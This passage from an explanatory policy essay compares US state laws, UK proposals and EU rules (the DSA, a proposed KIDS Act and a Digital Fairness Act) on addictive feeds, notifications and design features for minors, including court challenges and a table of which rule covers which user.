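But they still spent the other four-fifths of that time, and neither state's definition of a feed covers what may have kept them there. Under both laws, a personalised feed that shows a teenager ten physics videos and then stops is an "addictive feed", but an endless chronological feed with autoplay is not, even if she follows 2,000 accounts and scrolls until 3 a.m. Streaks, energy timers and loot boxes don't affect whether a feed meets either definition.

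The two laws also restrict notifications, which shows that legislators knew personalisation wasn't the only problem. New York bars notifications about addictive feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent, and California's restriction also covers school hours.

NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged California's law as a violation of free speech. A district judge blocked the restrictions on notifications but not those on feeds. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit also let the feed provisions stand for the time being, though it blocked a rule that would have hidden "like" counts from minors by default. The court reasoned that some personalised feeds may express a platform's views and others may not, so NetChoice couldn't defeat the rule for all of them at once. Meta, Google and TikTok sued separately that November.

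The states may have chosen the kind of feed that is hardest to defend as speech, since the Supreme Court's ruling in Moody didn't settle whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. But a company whose feed also reflects its own rules, such as those on hateful posts, can argue that it is partly an editor. The laws' phrase "in whole or in part" covers both kinds of feed, which makes the laws harder to evade but easier to challenge in court.

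New York's law is taking longer to come into force. The state's attorney general proposed rules in September 2025, and the law takes effect 180 days after she finalises them. The proposed rules would cover platforms whose users spend at least 20% of their time on addictive feeds. As enacted, California's law requires companies to check users' ages from 1 January 2027. Until then, it restricts feeds only for users a company actually knows are minors.

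American courts have been less receptive to a European-style duty to assess risk. Bloomberg Law's *UK Sets Example for How US Can Weaken Algorithms Targeting Kids* describes a different California law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code, which would have required companies to assess whether their algorithms could harm minors. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions about what content might harm children. American legislators therefore have a legal reason to prefer a definition based on how a feed works, even though it covers less of the problem.

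Britain is considering rules based on time. In 2026 the government announced plans to ban social media for under-16s, and Slaughter and May reported in July that the government was also considering compulsory breaks in infinite scrolling and overnight curfews for under-18s. A curfew wouldn't require anyone to decide which features are addictive. It could stop a sixteen-year-old from watching until one in the morning, but it would also cut off a seventeen-year-old talking to a cousin in Australia, and it wouldn't limit scrolling in the afternoon. China's experience with limits on gaming time suggests that many teenagers would borrow a parent's account.

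### Who gets to decide

The four users are adults, so the KIDS Act and the state laws aren't meant for them. If they were all sixteen, and the loot-box buyer had spent his savings instead of his rent, the rules would apply to them roughly as follows.

| Rule | Late-night watcher | Forty-hour player | Streak keeper | Loot-box buyer | Who has most discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 (in force) | Covered on a very large platform | Usually not covered | Usually not covered | Usually not covered | The Commission |
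| KIDS Act, Article 9 (proposed) | Covered | Not covered, though other rules for games may apply | Covered only on social media and video platforms | Not covered | The Commission and national authorities |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | Can turn off autoplay and endless scroll | Can ignore the switch | Can turn off the streak | Not helped by this article | The user |
| New York and California feed laws | No personalised feed without a parent's consent | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | The parent |

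The two proposals would let the Commission add features to the list in Article 6 of the KIDS Act and update Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act without a full new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome the second power and would extend it to unfair practices offline. Both powers are sensible for technology that changes every few months, because designers could otherwise replace a listed feature with an unlisted one. But companies and users couldn't know from the law alone what the list will contain in three years, and the Commission would both help write the list and enforce it against the largest platforms.

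National authorities would supervise most smaller services, as well as games that fall outside the DSA. Galissaire warns that the same feature could come under the DSA, the KIDS Act, the AI Act and consumer law at once. A studio might then have to satisfy several authorities that interpret "excessive" differently.

Parents would have quite different powers under New York's law and the European KIDS Act. In New York, a parent could consent to the personalised feed and restore everything the law had removed, even without knowing what a recommender system does. Under the KIDS Act, the parent of a fourteen-year-old could lower the one-hour daily limit but not raise it, even if they know their child very well and the child spends the time learning to edit films.

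Companies keep more discretion than the table suggests. Under the DSA, they choose which experiments to run and then write the first risk assessment. Under Article 17 of the draft, they would design the off switch, decide which menu it goes in and write the message that appears when someone uses it. Another article of the draft bans interface designs that undermine the new rules, so a switch buried deep in the menus would probably be illegal. A regulator would take longer to deal with a visible switch that has a discouraging label, such as "Reduce video quality of experience".
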